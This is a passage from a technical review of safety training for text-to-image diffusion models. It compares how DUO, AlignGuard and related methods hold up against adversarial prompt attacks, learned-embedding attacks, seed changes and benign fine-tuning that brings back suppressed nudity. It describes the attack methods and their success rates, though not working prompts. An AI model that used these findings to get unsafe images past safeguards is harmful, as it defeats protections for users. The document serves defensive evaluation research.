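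AlignGuard's 8 percent on MMA-Diffusion does not show that it is more robust than T2I-SPO, because the two were tested on different prompts. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on prompts derived from CoProV2, which drew unsafe images from the untuned model only 43 percent of the time. In Yousaf and colleagues' test, MMA-Diffusion succeeded on the untuned model 80 percent of the time. If the prompts Ruan and colleagues used were about as strong as Yousaf's, T2I-SPO removed a little over 60 percent of the unsafe images.

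The choice of prompts matters a lot, even without an adversarial search. Ruan and colleagues ran several models on sexual prompts from the NSFW-56K dataset. The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced inappropriate images for 57 percent of them, AlignGuard for 20 percent and T2I-SPO for 14 percent. These ordinary prompts from a new source got more unsafe images out of AlignGuard than any of the four attacks its developers tried.

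The main evaluation of SafeDiffusion-R1 has no adversarial prompts. Kumar and colleagues used the ordinary prompts in I2P and more than 2,200 nudity prompts generated with the chatbot Grok, which also helped produce their training prompts. On nudity prompts, the average unsafe score from NudeNet fell from 0.99 to 0.002. They also tested nine samplers, the procedures that turn the denoiser's predictions into a finished image, and by the end of training all nine gave scores near zero. Both results are encouraging, but neither test included deliberate attempts to get around the training.

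Kumar and colleagues examined prompts reworded with synonyms, fewer keywords and negations. They measured how the rewording and their steering method moved the text vectors that the reward uses. They did not measure what images the model produced, so how SafeDiffusion-R1 would respond to Ring-A-Bell or any other attack program is an open question.

### How other kinds of defense compare

Yousaf and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison of defenses against text attacks in July 2026. They tested eight existing methods and their own, SAGE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged each method's attack success rate over four attacks (MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) and the sexual prompts in I2P, which are not adversarial. They also measured how well each model's images matched their prompts using TIFA, a benchmark with about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions about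 the images, such as how many dogs an image shows.

| Method | Average attack success | TIFA score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.6% | 76.3 |
| SLD (steering during generation) | 59.8% | 73.9 |
| RECE (weight editing) | 18.1% | 74.8 |
| MACE (concept erasure) | 7.4% | 62.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 |
| DES (tuned text encoder) | 1.0% | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn (adversarial training) | 0.4% | 63.1 |

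The paper's main table of attack results, the source of these averages, includes no preference-trained model, so it shows how strong other defenses can be against text attacks but not how preference training compares with them. On Ring-A-Bell alone, SAGE let through 2.8 percent, or three images if the set had about 107 prompts, as the published percentages suggest. DUO let through roughly 10 percent of its own Ring-A-Bell prompts. DUO looks weaker on this comparison, since both teams used NudeNet, but they may have used different prompts or counted different body parts.

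SAGE changes a different part of the model, the text encoder. It trains the encoder to give an unsafe prompt nearly the same vectors as a safe one and leaves the denoiser frozen. All the attacks in the comparison work through the text input, so they all pass through the retrained encoder. This makes low attack success rates easier to reach, but the denoiser keeps whatever it learned about unsafe images.

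The TIFA column is also relevant to preference training. Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score are too coarse to show how much a defense degrades images for harmless prompts. DES has a better FID than the untuned model, yet it loses 6 percent on TIFA overall and 13 percent on questions about food. They trace the loss to the text encoder, where safety tuning moves the vectors for harmless prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. SAGE adds two penalties to prevent this. DUO and AlignGuard don't change the text encoder, so this mechanism shouldn't affect them. However, their developers checked general image quality mainly with FID, CLIP score and LPIPS, so they could have missed small failures in counting or colour.

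### Replayed prompts and fitted prompts

A list of old prompts is a weaker test of a safety-trained model than an attack fitted to that model. A replay test takes prompts that often made the original model draw unsafe images and measures how often, on average, they still do after safety training. A fitted attack searches for prompts that often make the safety-trained model draw unsafe images. It can start from the old list and keep whatever still works, so with enough tries it should do at least as well as the replay test.

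Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 possible wordings defeat the original model. After training, only 20 do, and 5 of these are among the old 200. Replaying the old list gives an attack success rate of 2.5 percent, but someone who can search all 1,000 needs to find only one of the 20, and 15 of those are not on the old list. Replay tests whether the known wordings still work, while the fitted attack also searches for new ones. A low replay score is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

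How much replaying old prompts weakens an attack depends on which parts of the model the attack uses to find them. Ring-A-Bell uses the text encoder, which DUO leaves unchanged, so running it again against DUO would produce the same kind of prompts. Replaying is therefore a fair test of DUO against Ring-A-Bell, but Ring-A-Bell can't find weaknesses in DUO's denoiser. Replaying would weaken the attack more with SAGE, which changes the encoder, because text that matched an unsafe prompt under the old encoder may not match it under the new one.

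The published tests of preference-trained models with adversarial prompts sort as follows.

| Model and test | Fitted to the tuned model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DUO, nudity: Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt (Park and colleagues) | No, existing prompts | Nearly 90% defense success |
| DUO, violence: Ring-A-Bell (Park and colleagues) | No, existing prompts | Lower than for nudity, chart only |
| DUO, nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Best trade-off of four methods, chart only |
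| AlignGuard: four attacks (Liu and colleagues) | Not stated | 7 to 12% unsafe |
| T2I-SPO: SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion (Ruan and colleagues) | Not stated | 5.5% and 30.2% unsafe |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues) | No adversarial test in the main evaluation | None |

Park and colleagues fitted two attacks to the tuned DUO model. Concept Inversion learns an embedding rather than searching for wording. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts using the tuned model's gradients, so it needs a copy of the weights. They report that DUO was Pareto-optimal under UnlearnDiffAtk, meaning that none of the rival erasure methods (ESD, UCE and SPM) was both safer and better at preserving ordinary images. DUO could still fail often if its rivals fail more often or damage more ordinary images. Without the underlying rates, the result supports DUO's ranking but does not show that it withstands a fitted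 attack.

It is unclear whether the attacks on AlignGuard were optimised against AlignGuard itself, because Liu and colleagues say that they optimised prompts from their test set but not which model they used. Their P4D result suggests that they used a different model or that the search failed. A successful attack on AlignGuard should have raised its unsafe rate above the 7 percent for plain prompts, but P4D left it at 7 percent. The requirement that prompts look innocent may explain some of this, since it rules out the most explicit wording.

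Park and colleagues themselves warn that new attacks may defeat DUO, and advise combining it with filtered training data or a safety checker.

### The same prompt with different noise

The software derives an image's starting noise from a number called the seed. Many safety tests use one fixed seed so that all models start from the same noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues show that this can hide failures. They used ordinary prompts to generate 4,000 images from models that had supposedly unlearned a concept, and the concept was still present in nearly 1,000 of them. They then looked only at prompts that had given a safe image with the benchmark's seed. When they changed only the starting noise, without optimising it or the prompt, the concept came back in up to 55 percent of generations, depending on the method.

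The 55 percent is the worst result among the methods, and it is surprisingly high. Prompts that pass with a typical seed should be safer than average, so they should fail less often on other seeds than the full set does. If they still fail more than half the time, either that method fails on most prompts or the benchmark's seed was unusually favourable, and in both cases the single-seed score was misleading.

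Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to how unlearning methods choose their training noise. Only some starting points lead the model to draw the concept at all. When training picks starting points at random, many updates go to images that were already safe, and the dangerous regions get little attention. Their remedy gives each starting noise x a weight:

w(x, c) = A(x, c) / Z(c)

Here c is the prompt, A is a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image generated from starting noise x contains the concept, and Z is the average of A over all starting noise. This weighting concentrates training on the noise that still produces the concept. Across four existing unlearning methods, it cut the rate at which nudity reappeared under new noise by an average of 67 percent. It also made adversarial attacks less successful, so some of the weakness they exploit may come from the same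 gaps in training.

These results concern unlearning, and the effect on preference-trained models could be larger or smaller. DUO avoids part of the problem for nudity because a detector screened its training pairs, so none uses a starting point that was already safe. But its 256 pairs cover very few of the possible starting points. SafeDiffusion-R1 draws new noise throughout training, which should give it wider coverage.

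Published tests of preference-trained models across random seeds are limited. Ruan and colleagues used one fixed seed for all their evaluations. Park and colleagues repeated their DUO experiments with four seeds and found that the trade-off curves between defense and preservation barely changed, so the 90 percent figure is unlikely to be the result of a lucky seed. Individual prompts may still be unsafe on some seeds, because different prompts can fail each time without changing the average.

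The overall rate of unsafe images does not show whether a user can get one by repeating a prompt. A 10 percent rate could mean that one prompt in ten always produces an unsafe image and the rest never do, in which case repeating a safe prompt gains nothing. It could also mean that every prompt produces an unsafe image 10 percent of the time. The chance of at least one unsafe image in n tries is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent after ten tries and over 99 percent after fifty. Even a 1 percent rate, spread evenly across prompts, gives a 39 percent chance after fifty tries. A benchmark that draws one image per prompt gives the same score in both 10 percent cases. Telling them apart requires drawing many images per prompt and counting the failures for each prompt.

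## Does it survive learned inputs that are not words?

Learned embeddings allow a broader question than any search over wording: does any input at all still lead the tuned model to unsafe images?

### A question of existence

Write ε̂′ for the denoiser after safety training. For a conditioning vector c, its error on a set of unsafe images is

E(c) = average of ‖ε − ε̂′(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where the average runs over the images, noise samples and time steps. The question is whether some c makes E(c) about as low as the original model's error on the same images with a fitting prompt. Testers also generate pictures with the vector, because almost any denoiser can clean up a slightly grainy photograph of something it has never seen, so a fairly low error proves little by itself.

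A single learned embedding that produces unsafe images is strong evidence that the tuned model kept its knowledge of them. The search for the embedding doesn't change the model's weights, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the embedding is only 768 numbers, too few to describe much of what bodies look like in many poses and settings. Most of that information has to come from the denoiser. Safety training must therefore have broken the link between the images and the words that used to produce them, without removing the model's knowledge of the images.

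A failed search proves much less, because it shows only that one search found nothing. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, define a measure that would settle the matter:

L* = the smallest L for which the maximum over p in D_L of P(unsafe image | p) exceeds ε

Here D_L is the set of inputs of complexity L, such as vectors whose coordinates each take one of L evenly spaced values, and ε is a small tolerated probability. A high L* means that only a very finely specified input produces an unsafe image. Pham and colleagues could compute L* only for a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a conditioning vector of eight numbers. With five values per coordinate, the grid has 5⁸, or 390,625, points. With 768 coordinates and two values each, it has about 10²³¹ points, too many to check, so testers use an optimiser, which may settle on a poor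 vector when a better one exists.

In the toy model, Pham and colleagues suppressed the digit 0 in two ways. A model trained to draw other digits when asked for a 0 still drew zeros, with high probability, from other inputs. Subtracting a task vector, the weight change produced by fine-tuning on zeros, lowered that probability at every grid resolution. In large models, too, many inputs can produce the same concept. *SuMa* (2025), a paper on erasure, describes learning a vector for a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4, blocking it and learning another. The first four vectors all carried significant information about the concept.

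Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, measured how far learned embeddings undo seven concept erasure methods, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and its accuracy on concepts that should have survived.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
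|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

The seven methods look similar with plain prompts but differ sharply with learned embeddings, and those that best resist the embeddings do the most damage to unrelated concepts. UCE, ESD-x and RECE edit only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u, like DUO, edits the other layers, and the concept returns about half as often with ESD-u as with those three.

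The gradient ascent row, for a method that raises the model's error on images of the concept, also includes a failed search. The learned embedding recovered the concept no more often than plain prompts did, yet UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts, recovered it in 6.5 percent of images. Lu and colleagues also recovered a church by adding extra randomness during generation where both input searches had failed. None of the seven methods uses preference pairs, so these rates don't carry over to DUO, but a failed search on DUO would likewise not show that the concept is gone.

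### DUO against a learned embedding

Park and colleagues ran Concept Inversion against the tuned DUO models, added each learned vector to I2P prompts, and checked the images with the same judges as before. For nudity, they report a defense success rate of nearly 90 percent, about the same as for text attacks.

For this kind of attack, they recommend a β of 250 instead of 500, which barely affects FID but changes individual images more. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the DUO nudity models in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The average similarity to the original model's images (1 − LPIPS) was 0.70 at β = 500 and 0.54 at β = 250.

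Ring-A-Bell prompts produced ordinary safe pictures, while Concept Inversion produced what Park and colleagues call "completely corrupted images". They found it hard to block learned embeddings reliably unless the output moved far outside the range of natural images. They conclude that a defense against attacks that use gradients has to remove the model's internal features completely rather than bypass them.

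A corrupted image counts as a success for the defense because NudeNet finds no nudity in it. That may be the right verdict for a user, but it doesn't show whether any input can still make the model produce a nude image. The model may no longer be able to denoise nude images under any conditioning. Or training may have broken the denoiser's response only around the vectors that this search tends to find, in which case a different search could still find one that works. The error E(c) on the unsafe images would help distinguish these possibilities, but Park and colleagues don't report it. About one image in ten was still flagged as nude. Unless those flags are mistakes, DUO only partly survives learned inputs, even at the settings they recommend.

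Park and colleagues report that the attack easily got around ESD, UCE and SPM, the three erasure methods in the comparison. They give success rates only as curves, so the size of DUO's lead has to be estimated from a chart. DUO was less effective at blocking violence than nudity. The paper's violence examples for Concept Inversion come from a model trained at β = 1000, a weaker setting than the 500 used for the Ring-A-Bell examples. Park and colleagues recommend the opposite order for nudity and don't explain the difference.

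DUO gave the best trade-off of the four methods against the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk. That attack is limited to actual text, so the result doesn't cover vectors that no text produces. But Lu and colleagues' table shows that UnlearnDiffAtk can succeed where a learned embedding fails, so the two tests are complementary.

On Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer that processes text and image features together, β = 250 gave an FID of 20.49, slightly better than β = 500. So the lower setting did not reduce image quality by that measure on this newer architecture either.

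Almost all the evidence on this question for preference training comes from DUO. The four attacks that Liu and colleagues report for AlignGuard all search for text.

### Steering away from a learned vector

Shin and colleagues used Concept Inversion as a defense. Their starting point was a practical question: if a developer has already trained a model to be safe, does it help to steer it away from unsafe content during generation as well? One such steering method, SLD, changes the noise estimate at each step:

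ε̂_safe = ε̂(∅) + λ[ε̂(p) − ε̂(∅)] − μ[ε̂(n) − ε̂(∅)]

Here p is the user's prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, n is a list of unwanted terms such as "nudity", and λ and μ set the strength of each part. The last term pushes the image away from what the model would draw for n. The SAFREE method instead adjusts the prompt's vectors when they come too close to those of the unwanted terms.

Shin and colleagues applied both to DUO models trained at four values of β, first with words for the unwanted content and then with a vector learned from each tuned model. DUO is the only unlearned model in these experiments, although the paper's title is more general. The table shows defense success rates on 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 150 violence prompts from I2P.

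| Test | β | DUO alone | SLD, words | SAFREE, words | SLD, learned vector | SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 90% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Nudity | 500 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| Nudity | 1000 | 72% | 72% | 68% | 99% | 96% |
| Nudity | 2000 | 44% | 48% | 57% | 94% | 95% |
| Violence | 250 | 61% | 56% | 54% | 62% | 74% |
| Violence | 500 | 75% | 77% | 79% | 81% | 93% |
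| Violence | 1000 | 61% | 76% | 79% | 88% | 95% |
| Violence | 2000 | 19% | 58% | 57% | 76% | 83% |

For nudity, word-based guidance adds little. At β = 500, adding SLD to DUO blocks one more prompt out of 95, and adding SAFREE blocks eight fewer. Shin and colleagues also call the gains on violence marginal, but at β = 2000 DUO alone blocks only 19 percent, and adding either method raises that to nearly 60 percent. Word-based guidance therefore adds little to a strongly trained model but is useful for a lightly trained one, at least for violence. Violence was judged with Q16, so small differences in those results mean little.

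Their explanation is that an unlearned model no longer responds to explicit unwanted terms. This makes sense for SLD. If safety training has trained the denoiser to draw a clothed figure for "nudity", the last term in the formula no longer points away from nudity. The explanation fits SAFREE less well, since SAFREE edits the text vectors before they reach the denoiser, and DUO does not change the text encoder.

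Replacing the words with a learned vector improves the defense in every row, but it also changes the images more. For nudity at β = 500, similarity to the original model's images falls from 0.70 to 0.56 with either method. A fair comparison therefore uses settings that change the images equally. DUO trained at β = 2000 and steered by SLD with a learned vector blocks 94 percent of nudity prompts at a similarity of 0.71, almost exactly matching DUO alone at β = 500. At β = 1000, the combination blocks 99 percent at a similarity of 0.63, a rate that DUO alone never reaches. The gain is clearer for violence, where the combination blocks 88 percent at a similarity of 0.69, while DUO alone at its best setting blocks 75 percent at 0.63.

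These results bear on the existence question because steering away from a vector removes nudity only if the tuned model's prediction for that vector is related to nudity. A vector learned from the β = 500 model also worked on the other three models, with success rates between 91 and 100 percent. Shin and colleagues also gave this vector as a prompt to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced a harmful image. They infer that the tuned models still share a region of unsafe conditioning with the original.

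That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare this with steering away from a random vector or one learned for an unrelated concept. Steering changed the images a great deal, so some of the extra safety could come from general disruption. The paper also doesn't report how often the learned vector makes a DUO model draw nudity, which would be the direct test.

### Does the vector bring the content with it?

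An optimiser fits a learned embedding to unsafe images, so the embedding might carry their content into a model that had lost it. Pham and colleagues give this objection some support. They note that a more precisely specified embedding carries more information, and suspect that for some models a long enough input can always produce the unwanted output.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how much the tester is allowed to optimise. Some tests look for the starting noise that reproduces a given picture. For a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion, that noise has 16,384 numbers, against 768 for one learned embedding, so such a test can reproduce nearly anything. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), researchers cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, recovered the shuffled picture from an erased model and put the patches back in order. A measure of similarity to the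 word "church" fell by only 10 percent, although a classifier no longer recognised the building. *TINA+* (2026) reports that even a random diffusion model can yield images resembling the concept when the starting noise comes from plain inversion.

A single vector can carry much less information, and there is direct evidence that its success depends on what the model has learned. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), which introduced Concept Inversion, reports a control with two digit generators, one trained without one of the digits. Learned embeddings worked significantly worse for the missing digit. This supports reading a success as recovery of something the model had learned, but it doesn't rule out that the vector contributes something.

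In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) bypassed the conditioning and added fixed directions, derived from the original model, to the activations inside erased models. For nudity, a detector flagged the resulting images in 48 to 77 percent of tests, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6 percent for random directions of matched size. In a separate comparison, directions taken from a different concept brought back no nudity. These controls show that not just any disturbance restores the concept. But the directions could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so the erased model may have retained it or assembled it from what the direction supplied. Failing to restore a concept wouldn't prove it was gone either, because the test covers only the directions and strengths they tried.

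The control that would tell recovery from supply is a model that never learned the concept. It should have the same architecture and the same training data as the original, minus the unsafe images, and testers should search it with the same effort. If s is the attack's success rate on each model, the share of the original ability that survived safety training is roughly

(s_tuned − s_never) / (s_original − s_never)

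Suppose the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time on the original model and 60 percent on the tuned one. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time on the model that never saw such images, about 70 percent of the ability survived tuning. If it succeeds 55 percent of the time on that model, 20 percent survived, and most of the apparent recovery came from the vector.

Neither Park and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues ran this control for DUO. Training a second Stable Diffusion from scratch takes a lot of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data, but it is a poor substitute because it has a different text encoder and the filter missed some images. A test that needs less compute would follow the digit experiment by training two small generators, one of them on data without the unwanted class, then applying preference training to the other and running the same search on both.

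## Does it survive harmless fine-tuning?

Most people who fine-tune an image generator aren't thinking about safety. A studio that trains it on its own drawings, or a clinic that trains it on its own scans, has little reason to check afterwards whether the model has started to draw nudity again. If harmless training weakens the suppression, people can go a long time without noticing.

Four research teams have measured this effect, mainly for concept erasure. The broadest study, the SPQR benchmark, has no preference-trained model in its main tables.

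### The SPQR test

Alam and colleagues applied each of their eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned the result on about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They then gave the model harmful prompts and counted the unsafe images. The photographs contained nothing harmful, so any new unsafe images had to come from what the model had learned before the fine-tuning.

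They repeated the fine-tuning in three ways, which they call profiles. The lightest adds a rank-8 LoRA, the middle one changes only the cross-attention layers, and the heaviest changes every weight in the denoiser.

Solving the benchmark's formula for the robustness score R gives the change in harmfulness after fine-tuning:

Δh = ln((1 − R)/R)

An R of 0.5 means no change. The erasure method FMN (Forget-Me-Not) scores 0.149 after full fine-tuning, which corresponds to a rise of 1.74. RECE, which edits the weights directly, scores 0.980, which corresponds to a fall of 3.89.

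The paper's safety formula, S = 1 − h/100, implies that harmfulness h runs from 0 to 100. The scores support this, because some R values fall outside 0.27 to 0.73, the range possible if h ran from 0 to 1. FMN starts with a safety score of 0.884, or 11.6 percent harmful images. Read literally, its R means that fine-tuning raised that to about 13.3 percent. A rise of under two percentage points is hard to reconcile with the "safety collapse" that Alam and colleagues describe. They illustrate the collapse with striking examples but publish no unsafe-image rates from before and after fine-tuning, so its size is unknown.

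SalUn's impossible score is not the only problem with the literal reading of R. STEREO, another erasure method, starts with 0.8 percent harmful images and scores 0.923 after LoRA fine-tuning, which would require an impossible fall of 2.5 points. Alam and colleagues also repeated RECE's safety training after full fine-tuning and recovered 86 percent of its original safety level. There would have been nothing to recover if fine-tuning had made RECE safer, as its score of 0.980 implies on the literal reading. The paper describes a high R as meaning no significant loss of safety, which suggests a different scale, perhaps one on which 1 marks no change.

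The overall SPQR score has a similar problem. It is the harmonic mean of safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, and RECE's score is 0.608 in the paper's text but 0.956 in its table. The discrepancy probably comes from how prompt adherence is measured. One version of the paper uses raw CLIP similarity, which is about 0.29 for every good method, and another uses a rescaled value close to 1. For UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching from the raw to the rescaled value raises the overall score from 0.606 to 0.945 with no change in the model's behaviour.

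### Lighter training usually does less damage

The table gives R for five of the eleven methods under each profile. Higher is better.

| Method | All denoiser weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |

For seven of the eleven methods, LoRA fine-tuning did the least damage or tied for the least. STEREO had the largest gap of the five, scoring among the weaker methods under full fine-tuning and among the stronger ones under LoRA. FMN and AdvUnlearn, the least safe of the eleven before any fine-tuning, did badly under every profile, and AdvUnlearn did worst under LoRA. UCE and SPM, which are not in the table, also lost more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

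Alam and colleagues attribute the general pattern to size: a LoRA changes the model only within a small subspace, so it is unlikely to overwrite whatever carries the suppression. In support, they found that raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered ESD's score from 0.981 to 0.867 and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.671. But capacity doesn't fully explain the damage, because UCE scored 0.942 when they changed every weight, higher than at either rank.

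The profiles also differ in training length, with one to three passes through the data for LoRA and ten to twenty for full fine-tuning. The shorter training may partly explain why LoRA appears to weaken safety less. A user who trains a LoRA for much longer could weaken safety more than the benchmark suggests.

The ranking of methods held on other models. Alam and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning test for four methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and all four scores were within 0.01 of those on version 1.5. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, UCE scored 0.861 and ESD 0.603, both lower than on version 1.5, and AdvUnlearn again scored lowest, at 0.179. On FLUX, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer, UCE scored 0.910 and ESD 0.682. Newer architectures do not seem to protect erasure from fine-tuning.

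### The training data and the test prompts both matter

Alam and colleagues also fine-tuned all the denoiser weights on other harmless data: medical scans, drawings and paintings, and COCO photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi.

Fine-tuning on medical scans did less damage than fine-tuning on ordinary photographs to ten of the eleven methods. STEREO scored 0.960 after the scans and 0.383 after the photographs. This may be because a chest X-ray has little in common with the people in a typical unsafe image. Photographs with captions in other languages generally did more damage than those with English captions. ESD scored 0.684 with English captions and between 0.227 and 0.398 with the other four languages, and RECE's score fell from 0.980 to between 0.605 and 0.869. Since the photographs come from the same collection, the captions probably caused the difference. MACE,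 however, scored higher with Arabic captions than with English ones.

The results also depend on which harmful prompts are used. The main scores use a prompt set called ViSU. When Alam and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, ESD's score dropped from 0.684 to 0.020 and AdvUnlearn's from 0.159 to 0.011, while RECE still scored 0.727. They take this as evidence that fine-tuned models are especially weak against unusual prompts. However, Liu and colleagues found that an ESD model with no later fine-tuning already produced unsafe images for 43 percent of their Ring-A-Bell prompts. If R partly reflects how harmful a model is after fine-tuning, and not only how much it changed, then part of ESD's low score comes from a weakness it already had.

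Fine-tuning also improved image quality. FID, where lower is better, fell for all eleven methods, and CLIP score, which measures prompt adherence, rose or stayed the same. For EraseDiff, whose safety training had badly damaged its images, FID fell by 217. A company that checked only image quality and prompt adherence would conclude that the update had gone well, and would have to rerun its safety tests to detect the loss of safety.

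Repeating the safety training could also restore some of the lost safety. RECE recovered 86 percent of its original safety level this way, ESD 81 percent, and FMN 60 percent. Alam and colleagues call this a preliminary result from three methods.

### Raw rates after training on cartoons

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD. SDD trains the denoiser to treat a prompt for the unwanted concept like an empty prompt. The team then fine-tuned on three sets of cartoon images: a Pokémon set with no people, a Naruto set with human characters, and a set of anime drawings they collected to be near the border between safe and unsafe. They checked by hand that none of the anime drawings showed overt nudity.

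The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over blunt and subtle prompts. The "modular" rows use the team's own remedy, described below.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Borderline drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
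| ESD, modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The first row makes it possible to say how much of the suppression each fine-tuning run undid. If u is the rate for the untreated model after the same fine-tuning, the share lost is

(rate after − rate before) / (u − rate before)

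For ESD trained on all weights, the share is 18 percent after fine-tuning on Pokémon, 31 percent after Naruto and 70 percent after the borderline drawings. For SDD trained as a LoRA, it is 41, 48 and 71 percent. In every row without the remedy, more of the suppression is lost as the training images get closer to the suppressed concept, but even pictures of cartoon animals brought back a noticeable amount of nudity.

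The effect was stronger on explicit requests than the averages suggest. On one set of blunt prompts, fine-tuning on the borderline drawings raised the rate for ESD trained on all weights from 24 to 71 percent. The untreated model reached 77 percent after the same fine-tuning, so almost none of the suppression remained on these prompts.

Some of this relapse may be new learning rather than a return of old abilities. Fine-tuning on the borderline drawings raised the untreated model's rate of exposed body parts on harmless prompts from 14 to 23 percent, so the drawings evidently taught it to show more skin. The Pokémon and Naruto sets lowered that rate slightly, to 12 percent, so the relapses after them are harder to attribute to new learning.

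Unsafe images returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back towards their state before safety training and only then adapt to the new data. Models fine-tuned on a handful of images lost safety quickly and then levelled off, whereas those fine-tuned on hundreds kept getting worse. With SDD, up to 70 percent of generated images were unsafe in some runs.

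### Is a LoRA safer or more dangerous?

Kim and colleagues report that a safety LoRA followed by a second LoRA for style is especially fragile. In one comparison on Pokémon images, adding the style LoRA raised the rate of unsafe images from 3.9 to 20.0 percent. When they trained both the safety and the style into all the weights, the rate rose from 9.2 to 13.6 percent. With safety in all the weights and only the style in a LoRA, the rate barely changed, from 9.2 to 8.9 percent.

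Where the safety training sits in the model may partly explain why this result differs from SPQR, in which LoRA fine-tuning was usually the mildest kind. In SPQR, Alam and colleagues added a new LoRA on top of ESD, and ESD's score held up well. The corresponding combination in Kim and colleagues' comparison also barely changed. The large rise came when the safety training was itself a small adapter.

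But the evidence for that is mixed even within the paper. In the larger table above, ESD trained as a LoRA was safer after fine-tuning on every set than ESD trained on all the weights. SDD showed the reverse on all three sets, although the gap on the borderline drawings was under one point. The two comparisons use different prompts and different measures, and a result that changes with the prompt set is not a firm basis for ranking the two designs. The ranking matters for preference training because DUO and AlignGuard are both LoRAs.

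### Taking the safety adapter off during fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues' remedy, modular LoRA, relies on the fact that an adapter can be separated from the weights. Normally, the fine-tuned model is

W′ = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

where W₀ is the original model, ΔW_safe is the safety LoRA and ΔW_ft is a style LoRA trained while the safety LoRA is in place. The modular version removes the safety LoRA, trains the style LoRA on the original model alone, and then adds both:

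W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft

The two style adapters learn different things. ΔW_ft is trained with the safety LoRA attached, and partly cancelling that LoRA may be the quickest way to reduce the training loss, so ΔW_ft can learn its opposite. ΔW*_ft is trained on the original model, where there is no safety LoRA to cancel. Kim and colleagues support this explanation with an experiment in which they trained adapters on five photographs of a pair of sneakers, then attached them to the original model without any safety LoRA. The model produced harmful images 62 percent of the time with the adapter trained alongside the safety LoRA, and 32 percent with the one trained without it. Learning the sneakers alone should not cause that difference, which suggests that the first adapter had learned something else as well.

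The remedy worked well on nudity. With SDD, the modular version produced less nudity after every fine-tuning run than before it, and with ESD the nudity rate rose to 8.5 percent at worst. The modular version also learned the new subjects about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. It worked less well on broader harms, where ESD was never very effective. The rate of inappropriate images rose from 41 percent before fine-tuning to an average of 49 percent afterwards, compared with 67 percent for an ordinary LoRA.

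Modular LoRA needs the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can detach the safety adapter, train, and reattach it. Someone who downloads the model can do the same only if the developer publishes the adapter separately, but then they can also leave it off. Liu and colleagues advise merging the AlignGuard adapter into the weights to make it harder to remove. Merging would prevent users from applying the modular method, so a developer who releases a model has to choose between the two protections. Kim and colleagues describe Modular LoRA, their own method, as an intermediate solution.

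### Concept resurgence

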